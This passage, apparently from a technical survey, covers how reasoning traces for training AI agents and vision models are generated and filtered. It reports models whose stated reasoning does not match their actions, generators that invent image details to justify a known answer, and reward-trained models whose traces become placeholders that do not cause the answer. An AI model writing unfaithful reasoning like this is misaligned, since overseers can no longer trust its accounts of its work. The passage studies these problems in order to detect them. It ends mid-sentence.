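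The obvious response is to take more samples, preferably on the problems that need them. In one of the baselines that Zhang and colleagues built, every problem gets 30 attempts. A problem with fewer than 15 correct attempts gets 30 more, and one with at most one correct attempt gets another 200, for a total of 260. That many attempts would almost certainly produce at least one correct trace for a problem with a 2% success rate, but would have only a 23% chance of doing so if the rate were 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues report that their own method, which gives the generator hints on hard problems, trained better students than this kind of sampling did.

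More samples also bring diminishing returns in training. In *MobileIPL*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent at Xiaomi by sampling its reasoning without the recorded action. The agent describes the screen, thinks about the task, decides on an action and locates it on the screen. At each stage it samples several continuations, and a rule scores the final actions against the recorded one. The agent then trains on pairs of better and worse continuations. After one round of training, its accuracy on AITZ, another set of recorded phone tasks, was 64.0% with two samples per stage, 65.3% with three and 65.9% with four. Going from three samples to four added only 0.6 points but took much more computation, since by the researchers' count it raises the minimum size of the sampling tree from 27 to 64.

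A stronger generator raises p. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.10, eight tries cover 57% of problems; the weaker generator would need about 42 tries to cover as many. In the AndroidControl tests by Yang and colleagues, four tries covered 50.8% of steps for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, 58.5% for the 7-billion version and 72.9% for the 72-billion version. The largest model did almost as well with one try (56.5%) as the 7-billion model with four. Using a stronger generator means the traces come from a different model than the student, but in the mathematics experiments, blind traces from other model families lowered the student's score by only a point or two.

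The variety of a model's samples can matter as much as the model's strength. Huang and colleagues sampled their agent's reasoning on 1,000 steps and counted how often at least one sample contained the recorded action. After ordinary fine-tuning, every sample was right on 68.7% of steps and only some were right on another 4%, so resampling rarely helped. They then trained a version that also learned from varied questions about phone screens. The share of steps with mixed results rose to 31%, and the share with at least one correct sample rose from 72.7% to 77.9%. But the share where every sample was right fell to 47%.

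Developers can also repeat the process, using each improved model to generate the next set of traces. Huang and colleagues' agent started at 57.5% on AITZ and reached 61.2%, 64.1%, 68.4% and 69.2% over four rounds. But repetition doesn't always produce correct traces for the hard problems. When Zelikman and colleagues ran the Self-Taught Reasoner on grade-school maths without hints, the model had correct traces for only 25% of the training questions after 36 rounds.

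The sampled data can also include very few examples of some kinds of action. In Huang and colleagues' first round, accuracy on clicks rose from 53.3% to 71.1%, but accuracy on pressing system buttons, such as "back", fell from 58.2% to 23.5%, a drop that overall accuracy would not reveal. Only 1.6% of the training pairs involved such presses. In the second round, that share grew to 10.9% and accuracy on them began to recover, but it was still only 51.7% after the fourth round.

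### Lucky guesses

Qin and colleagues argue that selecting the thought that leads to the correct action ensures that the reasoning "aligns causally" with that action. In blind sampling, the generator isn't given the recorded action, so that action can't shape the thought. But a thought that leads to the matching action may still be unsound, or the model may not have needed it to find the action.

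Suppose a model derives the answer to a question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among five options. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right by derivation and 180 by luck, so 64% of the kept traces are guesses. If a guess is right only 2% of the time, as it might be when the answer is a number, 18 lucky attempts join the 100 derivations, and the share is 15%. In general, if d is the chance of deriving the answer and g the chance that a guess is right, then

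share of guesses = (1 − d)g / [d + (1 − d)g].

The next table gives this share for two levels of ability.

| | Two options (g = 50%) | Five options (g = 20%) | Open answer (g = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the answer 10% of the time | 82% | 64% | 15% |
| Derives the answer 1% of the time | 98% | 95% | 66% |

These traces all come from the model's own posterior, as an earlier section explained, but the posterior includes its lucky guesses.

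Taking more samples doesn't change the share of guesses among the correct traces for a single question, but it does change the share across the training set, because it adds questions the model can rarely derive. If the model derives the answer to a five-option question only 1% of the time and otherwise guesses, each attempt has a 21% chance of being right. Eight attempts will then produce at least one correct trace 85% of the time, and 95% of correct traces will be guesses. High coverage of hard multiple-choice questions can therefore come almost entirely from traces with bad reasoning.

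Lucky guesses partly explain why the Self-Taught Reasoner did worse when sampling at higher temperatures, such as 0.5 and 0.7. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% on CommonsenseQA, well above the 20% expected by chance. If 30% of guesses were right, lucky guesses would make up 73% of the kept traces from the model that derives the answer 10% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem on tasks with a high chance of a lucky answer.

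The temperature result comes from GPT-J, and a stronger model may gain more sound derivations from varied sampling. Huang and colleagues' agent improved with variety, reaching 65.4% accuracy after one round with the extra screen questions, compared with 62.9% without them. However, the variety came from broader training data, not a higher temperature, and the extra questions may also have taught the agent to read screens better.

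For a computer-use agent, the chance of a lucky match depends on the action. A model usually chooses among a few plausible buttons rather than clicking at a random point, so guessing the right one is more like answering a multiple-choice question. Scrolling down, waiting and going back have few details to get wrong, so a model can match them with almost any thought.

The model may also know where to click without reasoning. In the UI-TARS experiment on familiar benchmarks, the agent did slightly better with one attempt when it wrote no thought. On such tasks, the right click can follow a sampled thought that contributed nothing. A matching action is therefore weaker evidence that the thought helped than a matching answer to a hard maths problem, where the model usually needs the working.

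### Steps with several correct actions

The filter also discards good thoughts, because a recording contains only one of the actions that might have been right. In the flight example, it discards the plan to sort by price for this reason.

Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability. Let 𝒜* be the set of all actions that would correctly advance the task from the current screen, and let ã be the recorded one. If the label is right, a match with ã shows that an action is correct, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong. The model's real chance of acting correctly is

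P(action in 𝒜*) = P(ã) + η,

where η is the chance that it picks a correct action other than the recorded one. The filter counts all of η as failure. If a model picks the recorded action 30% of the time, another correct action 50% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, the filter discards 70% of its attempts, and five out of seven of those are sound.

Some of the low coverage in computer use may therefore come from the filter. Yang and colleagues tested each model with only the overall goal and then with an instruction for the single step, such as which button to press. Every model covered more steps in four tries when it had the step instruction. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, coverage rose from 72.9% to 90.2%. A step instruction tells the model which of several good actions the person took, but it also removes the need to plan, so rejected alternatives probably account for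 only part of the 17-point difference.

More tries can recover some of these steps, but the thoughts they select may be worse. Suppose the person in the flight example had scrolled down before choosing, although all three fares were already visible. A model that compares the fares will click the second flight and fail the check every time. A model that overlooks one of the fares might scroll down to look for more, and the pipeline would keep its thought.

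Wrong labels have an even worse effect. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps had errors in the type or position of the action before they corrected the dataset. On a mislabelled step, the filter discards every thought that leads to the right action and keeps only thoughts that lead to the recorded mistake. Showing the generator a wrong label is also harmful, since the model may invent a justification for it, but blind sampling makes such steps easier to spot. If a capable model never produces the recorded action in many tries, the label is worth checking.

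MobileIPL gives partial credit to an action that has the right type but doesn't exactly match the recorded one. The credit is higher when a click is nearer the recorded point, or when typed text shares more words with the recorded text. This helps when a click narrowly misses its target. It doesn't solve the problem that several actions may be correct, because a button's distance from the recorded click is a poor guide to whether it would also work.

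### What computer-use pipelines do

Most of the pipelines described so far, including CUA-Suite, OpenCUA and VideoAgentTrek, work backwards from the recorded action to write the reasoning. AGUVIS, an earlier agent for phones and websites, did the same. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o received the instruction, the previous actions and the current action, and wrote a brief thought. Those thoughts averaged at most 85 tokens, compared with 210 in the GUI-Libra dataset.

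The GUI-Libra generator is also given the recorded human action, but only as a reference. It may choose a different action if it can justify the choice, and later checks remove steps where the reasoning and the action disagree. The generator can therefore reject a bad label, and it doesn't have to find the recorded action unaided. However, its thoughts are still conditioned on the answer, which can bias it toward agreeing with the recorded action.

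*GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for steps that have no recorded action. A general-purpose model writes a thought and a description of the action it wants to take. A second model, trained on screens, then samples several precise actions that could carry out that description, and the general-purpose model filters out those that don't fit. The thought comes before the action, so it can't be a justification of a known click. But the filter only tests whether the action follows from the thought, so a wrong action can pass if the thought is wrong too.

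The same project works backwards when it creates examples of recovering from mistakes. In one method, Wu and colleagues insert a useless action into a successful recording, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. They then rewrite the thought at the next step to say that the action failed, as if the model had just discovered the mistake they planted.

The published comparisons are little help in judging whether blind thoughts make better computer-use agents. UI-TARS compares thoughts with no thoughts. MobileIPL comes closer, with an experiment that trained the agent only on its own fully correct samples. The agent scored 61.4% on AITZ, compared with 60.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning supplied with the dataset and 65.4% with the full method. The one-point gain over the supplied reasoning is small, and the two sets of reasoning differed in author and amount of data. The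 full method's larger gain came from also learning which samples were worse. This requires several blind attempts at the same step, but the gain isn't evidence about the quality of the thoughts that were kept.

Another approach is to let the agent carry out the whole task and check the result, so that any correct route counts. Qin and colleagues did this in a later stage of training, which they call online bootstrapping. Successive versions of UI-TARS attempted tasks on hundreds of virtual computers, writing a thought before each action. Rules removed runs with obvious faults, and a vision-language model scored the rest. People reviewed some of these and cut faulty ones off at the first error. The agent then trained on the remaining runs and tried again.

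Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, combined this kind of check with a hint. They started from 115 successful OSWorld runs by a stronger multi-model system. GPT-4o condensed each run into a short plan, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B then attempted the task with the plan in its prompt, choosing its own actions and writing its own reasoning. It succeeded on 88 of the 115 tasks, as judged by OSWorld's automatic checker. It had failed 54 of these in all five attempts without a plan, so blind sampling would probably have missed many of them.

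The researchers removed the plan from the prompt before training on these runs, much as STaR removed its hints, so a mild train-inference mismatch remains. They then combined the runs with reinforcement learning, replacing them with the agent's unaided successes as these appeared. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.9% to 32.1%, and from 5.7% to 10.3% on held-out tasks. These gains reflect the whole method, including the reinforcement learning, not just the quality of the traces.

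Checking the result requires a working copy of the computer and a program that can tell whether the task is done. OSWorld has 369 such tasks, while UI-TARS drew on about 150,000 public recordings. A recording of someone else's phone or desktop usually can't be restarted from the middle, so for most recorded steps, the only automatic way to check a thought sampled without the answer is still to compare the action it leads to with the one the person took.

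## Checking that the trace leads to its own answer

Even when a trace ends in the correct answer or action, its reasoning may not support that result, or the model may have reached the result without using the reasoning.

Suppose the question is which of 51, 53 and 57 is prime.

- "Large primes are odd, so the answer is 53." The answer is correct, but all three numbers are odd, so the trace doesn't support it.
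- "51 is 3 × 17 and 57 is 3 × 19, so the answer is 53." This trace supports the answer. But a model that has memorised the primes may give 53 a probability of 99% whether or not it writes the trace. In that case the trace didn't cause the answer.

The same words meet all three conditions (a correct answer, support and causation) if the model starts undecided and settles on 53 because it ruled out the other two numbers. A trace can also cause an answer without supporting it, for example if a model decides to pick the middle number and then does so.

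When a model writes a trace from a known answer, the trace can't have caused that answer. A developer can still test whether the trace supports the answer by giving the trace to a model that hasn't seen the answer and checking whether it reaches the same one. Whether a trace causes the answer matters again once the student model trained on these traces has to answer from its own.

### Hiding the action and predicting it again

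Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built such a test for *Recon*, their project on reconstructing the thoughts behind people's replies. Their example is a person in a café who orders a glass of orange juice. A model that knows about the order might explain it with "I was feeling thirsty", which is consistent with the order but would suit water better. "I like orange juice" explains this particular choice. To find traces of the more specific kind, the pipeline works as follows:

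1. The generator reads the conversation and the person's real reply, and writes four candidate traces.
2. For each candidate, a model reads the conversation and the trace, but not the real reply, and writes the reply it expects.
3. A judge model compares each predicted reply with the real one and scores it from 0 to 1 for style, intent and values.
4. The pipeline keeps the trace whose prediction scored highest.

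This takes nine model calls per reply instead of one. Thought bootstrapping isn't a practical alternative for free-form replies, because a model that hasn't seen the reply will almost never produce a matching one.

The researchers tested the traces as examples in a prompt rather than fine-tuning a student on them. For each new conversation, they looked up eight similar past exchanges involving the same person, added the traces, and asked a model to predict the person's next reply. They tested eight people, two each from US Supreme Court hearings, Prime Minister's Questions in the UK, podcasts and Reddit. The baseline was plain backward synthesis, which generates a single trace with the reply in view and keeps it. A judge picked the prediction closer to the real reply. Excluding ties, the selected traces won 54.7% of comparisons using Qwen3-8B and 53.5% using GPT-5-mini.

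These gains are small and depend partly on the judge. The same Gemini model selected the traces and judged the results. When GPT-5.6 Terra judged the Qwen3-8B results instead, the win rate fell to 52.1%, and only the Supreme Court hearings showed a clear advantage. Two human raters who compared 100 pairs of GPT-5-mini predictions were more favourable, with an average win rate of 60.7%, though they agreed on only 68% of pairs.

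There may not be much more to gain in this setting. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini played the person and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Predictions made with that reasoning won 56.4% of comparisons against predictions made with traces that Qwen3-8B wrote afterwards.

The researchers also used the reconstruction score as a reward for training the generator. They tried this only on Prime Minister's Questions, where the best of the four generators, a trained Qwen3-4B, reached a win rate of 70.0%. The other three reached 56.4%, 52.6% and 50.0%.

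Training only on the accuracy of the reply made the traces worse. Qwen3-8B wrote both a trace and a reply from the conversation, and the reward depended only on how close the reply was to the recorded one. Its traces won 38.4% of comparisons against backward synthesis. With this reward, a model can learn to write better replies without writing better traces. When *Recon* trains a generator, the model that writes the reply stays fixed, so the generator can increase its reward only by writing a more useful trace. Qwen3-8B also wrote its traces without seeing the recorded replies, so the traces may have pointed to different replies.

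### Thresholds and rankings

A developer who has access to a model's probabilities can run a similar test without a judge. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) did this in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, where the task is to predict the next product in a shopper's history. Let h be the history, y the right product and z a trace. The predictive utility of the trace is

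Δ = log p(y | h, z) − log p(y | h),

which is positive if reading the trace makes the right product more likely. GPT-5.4 wrote five traces for each history in three sets of Amazon data. A natural rule is to drop a history if none of its five traces has a positive Δ. This rule rejected only 2.4% of histories for video games, 3.2% for office products and 2.4% for industrial products.

Zhu and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing among the five traces for video games, keeping the later training the same. The final model ranked the right product first in 2.41% of test cases with a random trace, 2.48% with the first trace that had a positive Δ, and 4.43% with the highest-scoring trace. Requiring a positive Δ made almost no difference because 94% of traces met that threshold, so the improvement came from ranking the traces by score.

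The comparison may have been too easy, which would partly explain why so many traces passed. On the video game data, the average Δ was 3.16, which corresponds to making the right product about 24 times as likely. But the scoring model had learned to predict products after reading a trace, so it may have done unusually badly without one.

A good trace can also have a low Δ. If the history already makes the product nearly certain, even an excellent trace can't add much. This was the case for 11.5% of the traces for office products. A strict threshold would therefore discard good reasoning on easy questions.

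The benefit of ranking is also less certain than the comparison suggests. Choosing the best of three traces gave 2.77%, so most of the improvement came from the fourth and fifth, even though each extra candidate usually helps less than the one before. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5.4 was given the right product when it wrote the traces. If it was, the highest-scoring trace may sometimes be the one that hints at the product most clearly.

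### Thoughts that point to a different action

In recorded computer use, the reasoning usually names a button or a field, so a program can check whether it fits the click. For the GUI-Libra dataset, Yang and colleagues had a model write the reasoning, the type of action and a description of the target, but took the coordinates from the original recording. These can disagree if the recorded coordinates are wrong, if the model describes the wrong target or if it prefers a different action. Two filters remove such steps:

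- Qwen3-VL-8B predicts the action for each step ten times. If fewer than three predictions match the recorded action, the pipeline drops the step.
- A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reads the description of the target and draws a box around it on the screenshot. If the recorded click falls outside the box, the pipeline drops the step.

Of about 170,000 steps, 81,000 remained.

The box check catches a thought that leads to the wrong button, but it doesn't test the reasons for choosing the right one. In the earlier flight example, the thought that the second flight leaves at a convenient time would pass, even though the task was to find the cheapest flight.

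The repeated predictions don't test the reasoning, because Qwen3-VL-8B makes them from the task and the screen, without the trace. If the model predicts the recorded action 10% of the time on a step, that step has about a 7% chance of passing the filter, so the filter removes many of the same steps that blind sampling fails to cover.

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often trained phone agents take actions that don't match their reasoning. They ran six agents on three sets of recorded tasks and collected a trace and an action at each step. A separate model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, then predicted the action each trace implied, given the screen and the earlier steps. This is much like the reconstruction test, but the agents wrote these traces without seeing the recorded action.

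Dong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In an execution gap, the trace implies the recorded action but the agent does something else. In a reasoning gap, the agent takes the recorded action but the trace implies a different one. The table gives both as percentages of all steps, with the execution gap first. CAGUI is a set of tasks in Chinese-language apps.

| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
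|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |

The execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and dataset. For training data, however, the reasoning gap is the bigger concern, because thought bootstrapping that filters only on the action would keep traces that point to a different action unless it also checked for this mismatch. Across the 18 combinations, between 3% and 16% of the steps with the recorded action had such a trace.

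The measurements are rough because AgentCPM-GUI-8B's error rate is about as large as many of the gaps it is used to measure. Dong and colleagues had two people label a sample of traces and kept the cases where the two labels agreed. The model's output matched those labels in 77% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent and dataset.

Some apparent gaps are also harmless. In one example, an agent looking for podcasts in the *New York Times* app wrote that it should click the back button in the top left corner. It then pressed the phone's own back button, which was the recorded action. The evaluation counted the reasoning as wrong, even though both buttons would probably have led to the same place.

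The model that reads the traces may also fill in what they leave out. When AgentCPM-GUI-8B does the CAGUI tasks itself, it takes the recorded action on 91% of steps. So it may find the right button on the screen even when another agent's trace is vague, which would make that agent's reasoning look better than it is. This could account for part of GUI-Owl-7B's 21.8% execution gap on that dataset.

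### Telling support from copying

The reconstruction test favours traces from which the answer is easy to recover. Peng and colleagues' probabilistic anchoring score measures nearly the same property, but they treat a very high score as a sign that the trace encodes the answer. Both interpretations can be right, because a trace can make its answer easy to predict by giving good reasons for it or by repeating it. If the trace in the café example were "I will order a glass of orange juice", a model could predict the order by copying. Even the better of the two explanations in that example names the drink.

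By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a trace z, given the situation x and the action y, is proportional to p(z | x) · p(y | x, z). The reconstruction test estimates only the second factor, which is how well the trace predicts the action. It ignores the first, which is how likely the thought was before anyone knew the action. With some invented numbers for the café:

| Trace | Likely beforehand, p(z \| x) | Predicts the order, p(y \| x, z) | Product |
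|---|---|---|---|
| I was feeling thirsty. | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0150 |
| I like orange juice. | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.0240 |
| I will order a glass of orange juice. | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The reconstruction test ranks the copy of the order above the preference for orange juice, while the posterior p(z | x) ranks them the other way round. But the posterior is as hard to use in practice as importance weights, so developers need simpler ways to catch copying.

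One way to keep the trace from copying the reply is to forbid it. The generator's prompt in *Recon* tells it not to quote or allude to the reply. When the researchers trained a generator, they also had a judge check whether the reply appeared in the trace, and subtracted 2 from the reward if it did. The reward is otherwise at most 1, so a trace caught copying gets at most −1. But the judge looks for the reply itself or a close paraphrase, so it would probably miss a trace with the reply's key terms scattered through it, like the control text that Peng and colleagues made by adding a jumble of such terms to a blind trace.

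Another option is to delete the answer from the trace before the test. This works best when the answer is a single number or name. Cheng and colleagues tried their experiment with partial traces on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer is a grid of many entries. In 40.1% of cases, the weaker models, when made to answer at once, first succeeded before the complete grid had appeared. These early successes may not show that the reasoning supports the answer, because on average the trace had already given 82.8% of the entries by the time the models succeeded. Deleting only the complete grid would therefore leave most of the answer in place.

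When the weaker models could continue the reasoning, they first succeeded after seeing an average of only 37.7% of the entries. This version better tests whether the trace supports its answer, because the models had to work out the rest.

Any such test also needs a baseline without the trace, because the trace should get credit only for improving on what the model reading it can do alone. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that relies heavily on knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the trace had stated the answer, even when the models had to answer at once. But the models already differed in accuracy before reading any of the trace, so they probably knew some of the answers.

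It also helps to check where the answer first appears in a trace, as Lee and colleagues do with the answer-first rate. If a trace supports its answer, the answer should become easier to predict before the trace states it, whereas a copied answer should become predictable only once it is named.

As with the anchoring scores, blind traces for the same questions show how much recoverability is normal for a task.

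For open-ended replies, Peng and colleagues used a looser check that ignores wording. They asked whether each trace addressed the same request, took the same position and led to the same kind of reply as the reference answer. Four ways of writing traces all averaged between 0.989 and 0.996 out of 1. The check can confirm that traces stay on task, but like the threshold for recommendations, it is too easy to pass to be useful for choosing between the four methods.

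### Whether the model uses its own trace

A trace can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on the model's answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a trace supports the answer and whether it affects the answer.

They call their measure of support sufficiency. They delete the model's answer from its trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

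This tests whether the trace is complete on its own, which is a little different from whether it is sound. In the prime number example, the good trace becomes "51 is 3 × 17 and 57 is 3 × 19, so the answer is", followed by a gap. GPT-4o-mini could fill in 53 if it had the question, but the trace alone doesn't show that 53 was an option, so it would probably score 0. A trace that leads to the same wrong answer with and without the question would score 1.

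To measure causation, they cut the trace after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability it gives to its eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The causal importance of the trace is

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions (here, answering this way or not). A model that has memorised that 53 is prime gives it the same probability after every cut, so the score is 0. A model that changes its mind only near the end of the trace gets a high score, even if it changes its mind for a bad reason.

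Yu and colleagues used these measures to study reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18, the final causal importance was below 0.1. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, as its trace.

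This is probably because the models could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning. On puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly was on average about 5 points more accurate than one trained to reason first. On the other puzzles, the model trained to reason first was 18 points more accurate.

On the hardest problems in MATH, however, the same training raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Rewarding correct answers seems to improve the reasoning when the model needs it to reach the answer. The same may be true of thought bootstrapping, which also selects traces only by their final answers.

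Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the decline. In one, they took eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on traces from o3-mini, which had solved the problems itself. They trained on the reasoning but not on the final answers. After reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned on 64 or 512 traces scored about 0.4 for causal importance and about 0.65 to 0.75 for sufficiency, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without the traces. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces.

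The other method needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the reward, which generally raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by merely restating the question in its trace, so they also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and had not previously been trained to write long traces, so it is unclear whether a strong reasoning model would stop relying on its reasoning in the same way.

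## Checking the trace against the image

A support test checks whether an answer follows from the facts in a trace, but not whether those facts are true. The model running the test can usually check the facts against a text question, but for an image question, the trace has to describe what the image shows. A generator given the answer can invent visual details that would justify it, and a text-only test can't detect this.

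Suppose a bar chart shows that a library made 30 loans on Monday and 45 on Tuesday. The question is how many loans it made on the two days together, so the answer is 75. The generator misreads Tuesday's bar as 50. Without the answer, it adds 30 and 50 to get 80, and the final-answer filter discards the trace. If it is given the answer, it can change Monday's figure to 25 so that the total is 75, and the trace passes the filter.

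| Trace | Ends on 75 | Text supports its answer | Matches the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30, Tuesday 45, total 75 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monday 30, Tuesday 50, total 80 | No | Yes | No |
| Monday 30, Tuesday 50, total 75 | Yes | No | No |
| Monday 25, Tuesday 50, total 75 | Yes | Yes | No |

The trace with 25 and 50 passes both the final-answer filter and the text-only test because its arithmetic is correct. There are 76 pairs of non-negative whole numbers that add up to 75, so the total doesn't show which pair is on the chart. The trace pairs a bar of 30 with the words "Monday 25", so training on it trains the student model to misreport the chart.

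### Reasoning written for short labels

Labels in image datasets are often a single word or number. A person who counts the foods in a chart may write down "14" without listing them. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the missing reasoning for 193,000 questions about charts, documents, photographs, science and maths. GPT-4o was given the image, the question and the label, with instructions to explain the visual clues before answering, avoid saying that the label was correct, and end with its own answer. The pipeline then dropped traces whose answer differed from the label, but this filter doesn't compare the visual clues with the image.

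The traces were still useful for a student that reasoned poorly. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an open model, averaged 62.7% on eight benchmarks when it reasoned before answering. Fine-tuning on the short labels raised this to 65.6%, and fine-tuning on GPT-4o's traces raised it to 73.2%. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the labels added 0.6 points and the traces added 11. These gains don't show whether seeing the label made GPT-4o's traces better or worse, because no student was trained on traces that GPT-4o wrote without the label.

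Zhang and colleagues then also used incorrect traces. A student trained on both the traces and the labels wrote 32 new traces per question without seeing the label. They kept the questions that the student answered correctly between 25% and 85% of the time and randomly paired correct traces with incorrect ones. They trained on 64,800 pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the correct trace in each pair more likely relative to the incorrect one. The average score rose from 74.4% to 75.3%.

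A misreading that changes the answer mostly appears in the incorrect traces, so this training can discourage it. In one example, the trained model gave the word "Beef" a very low score where a trace should have listed lamb. But if the answer is still correct despite a misreading, the misreading ends up in the preferred trace and the training rewards it.

### How often the visual claims are false

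Such misreadings also occur when the generator hasn't seen the answer. *Bootstrapping Grounded Chain-of-Thought in Multimodal LLMs for Data-Efficient Model Adaptation* (Xia, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Steven, who has $1.28 and wants two shells that cost $0.72 and $0.60. A model's trace lists the prices as $1.24 and $0.16, adds them to get $1.40 and concludes correctly that he can't afford both. Both prices are wrong, but any total above $1.28 gives the same answer.

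In another of their examples, a table lists 204 fan letters for Thursday and 271 for Monday. Llama 3.2 misreads 271 as 274, adds the numbers to get 478, and then gives the correct answer, 475. The prompt for this question doesn't include the answer. A text-only support test would catch the fan-letter trace, since its numbers don't lead to its answer, but it would pass the shell trace.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured how often individual visual claims are false. They had a judge model describe the image in detail and then go through the trace sentence by sentence. It labels a sentence as perception if it refers to what is in the image, and as reasoning otherwise. It then marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image. In the library example, "Monday had 25 loans" is unfaithful perception, while "25 + 50 = 75" is reasoning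 and gets no mark. The unfaithful perception rate is

UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences.

Claude 4 Sonnet judged traces from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three multiple-choice tests of perception. The rate was 8.4% on MMVP, 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench. The model wrote these traces without the answers, so the rates don't include any extra invention that seeing the answers might cause.

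The share of traces with at least one false claim is probably higher than the rate per sentence. In a sample that two people labelled, traces had about three perception sentences each. If 13.4% of such sentences were false and the errors were independent, about 35% of traces would contain one. ThinkLite-VL answered 21.3% of the MMEvalPro questions incorrectly, so at least 14% of its traces would contain both a false visual claim and a correct answer. The real share may be lower because errors can cluster in the same trace, as in one labelled trace that had eight errors.

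Uppaal and colleagues found only a weak link between correct answers and faithful traces. Conversely, a model can describe an image accurately and then reason badly about it.

### Describing the image before reasoning

Asking a model to describe the image before it reasons can make it harder for the model to invent evidence. *See, Think, Learn*, by Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner to images in this way. Its prompt asks for a caption, then the reasoning, then a conclusion. The model writes all three without seeing the answer, and the pipeline keeps the trace if it ends on the correct option. The pipeline doesn't retry failed questions with a hint.

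For each question the model gets right, it also explains why each of the other options is wrong, with the correct option in its prompt. The pipeline removes the correct option from the prompt before training on these explanations. The explanations also start with a caption, so the model could fit its description of the image to the answer it was given.

Sharma and colleagues tested the parts of the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. These are its accuracies in per cent:

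| Training data | Commonsense questions | Language questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces without captions | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| Correct traces with captions | 64.6 | 48.3 |
| The same, plus explanations of wrong options | 67.2 | 55.9 |

Captions helped most on commonsense questions, while most of the gain on language questions came from text that the model wrote after being shown the answer. Explaining why an option is wrong is a different task from deriving the right one, and the explanations also added several training examples per question. The full method averaged 54.3% over four subjects, compared with 51.2% for the older Self-Taught Reasoner with hints, which still did better on natural science (53.9% against 50.5%).

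The pipeline doesn't check the captions. After training on captioned traces alone, the model produced a description of a breakfast buffet picture that included a fork and a knife that weren't there. An accurate caption doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In an example meant to show the method's strength, the model's reasoning describes a bench in a garden setting, which is typical of "public parks or backyards". Its answer is "public park", although "backyard" was also an option.

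### Tying facts to regions of the image

Xia and colleagues check individual facts by having the model mark where each one appears in the image. They call the result grounded chain of thought. They start with 8 to 128 questions with answers and VisCoT-7B, an open model trained to draw boxes around things in images.

1. Llama 3.2 writes a trace for each question.
2. A program picks out nouns and numbers from the trace, such as "Monday" and "271".
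3. VisCoT-7B draws a box around each of them in the image.
4. The pipeline cuts out the boxed region and has VisCoT-7B describe it. If the description matches the word or number, the pipeline keeps the box.
5. VisCoT-7B trains on the boxes that passed, then tries again. More boxes pass with each round.
6. After a set number of rounds, the pipeline inserts the coordinates of the correct boxes into the traces and fine-tunes the model on them.
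7. The fine-tuned model writes new traces with boxes. The pipeline keeps three per question that have the correct answer and correct boxes, and trains the model on those.

In step 4, the model reads a small piece of the image without seeing the trace, so the claim it is checking can't influence the reading. If the library chart printed its values, no region would contain the number 50, and a box for that number would fail the check.

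The researchers tested the method on five question sets: ChartQA and DVQA (charts), TabMWP (maths problems with tables), SROIE (receipts) and TAT-QA (financial reports). They compared it with the untrained model, with plain fine-tuning on questions and answers, and with distillation, which here means fine-tuning on Llama's traces without boxes. Grounded traces gave the best results on all five sets at every training size. With eight training questions, the average gain over the untrained model was only about two points, but it grew with more training questions.

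Distillation usually beat plain fine-tuning, except on TabMWP and DVQA when there were very few training questions. On ChartQA and TabMWP, plain fine-tuning hardly improved with more data. After training on 128 ChartQA questions, the model scored 20.4% with distillation and 25.2% with grounded traces, up from 10.1% before training.

Some of the gain over distillation may come from the format, because the model rewrites every trace in its own style. A better test of the box check is to train on the model's own traces with and without it. On TabMWP, the accuracies in per cent were:

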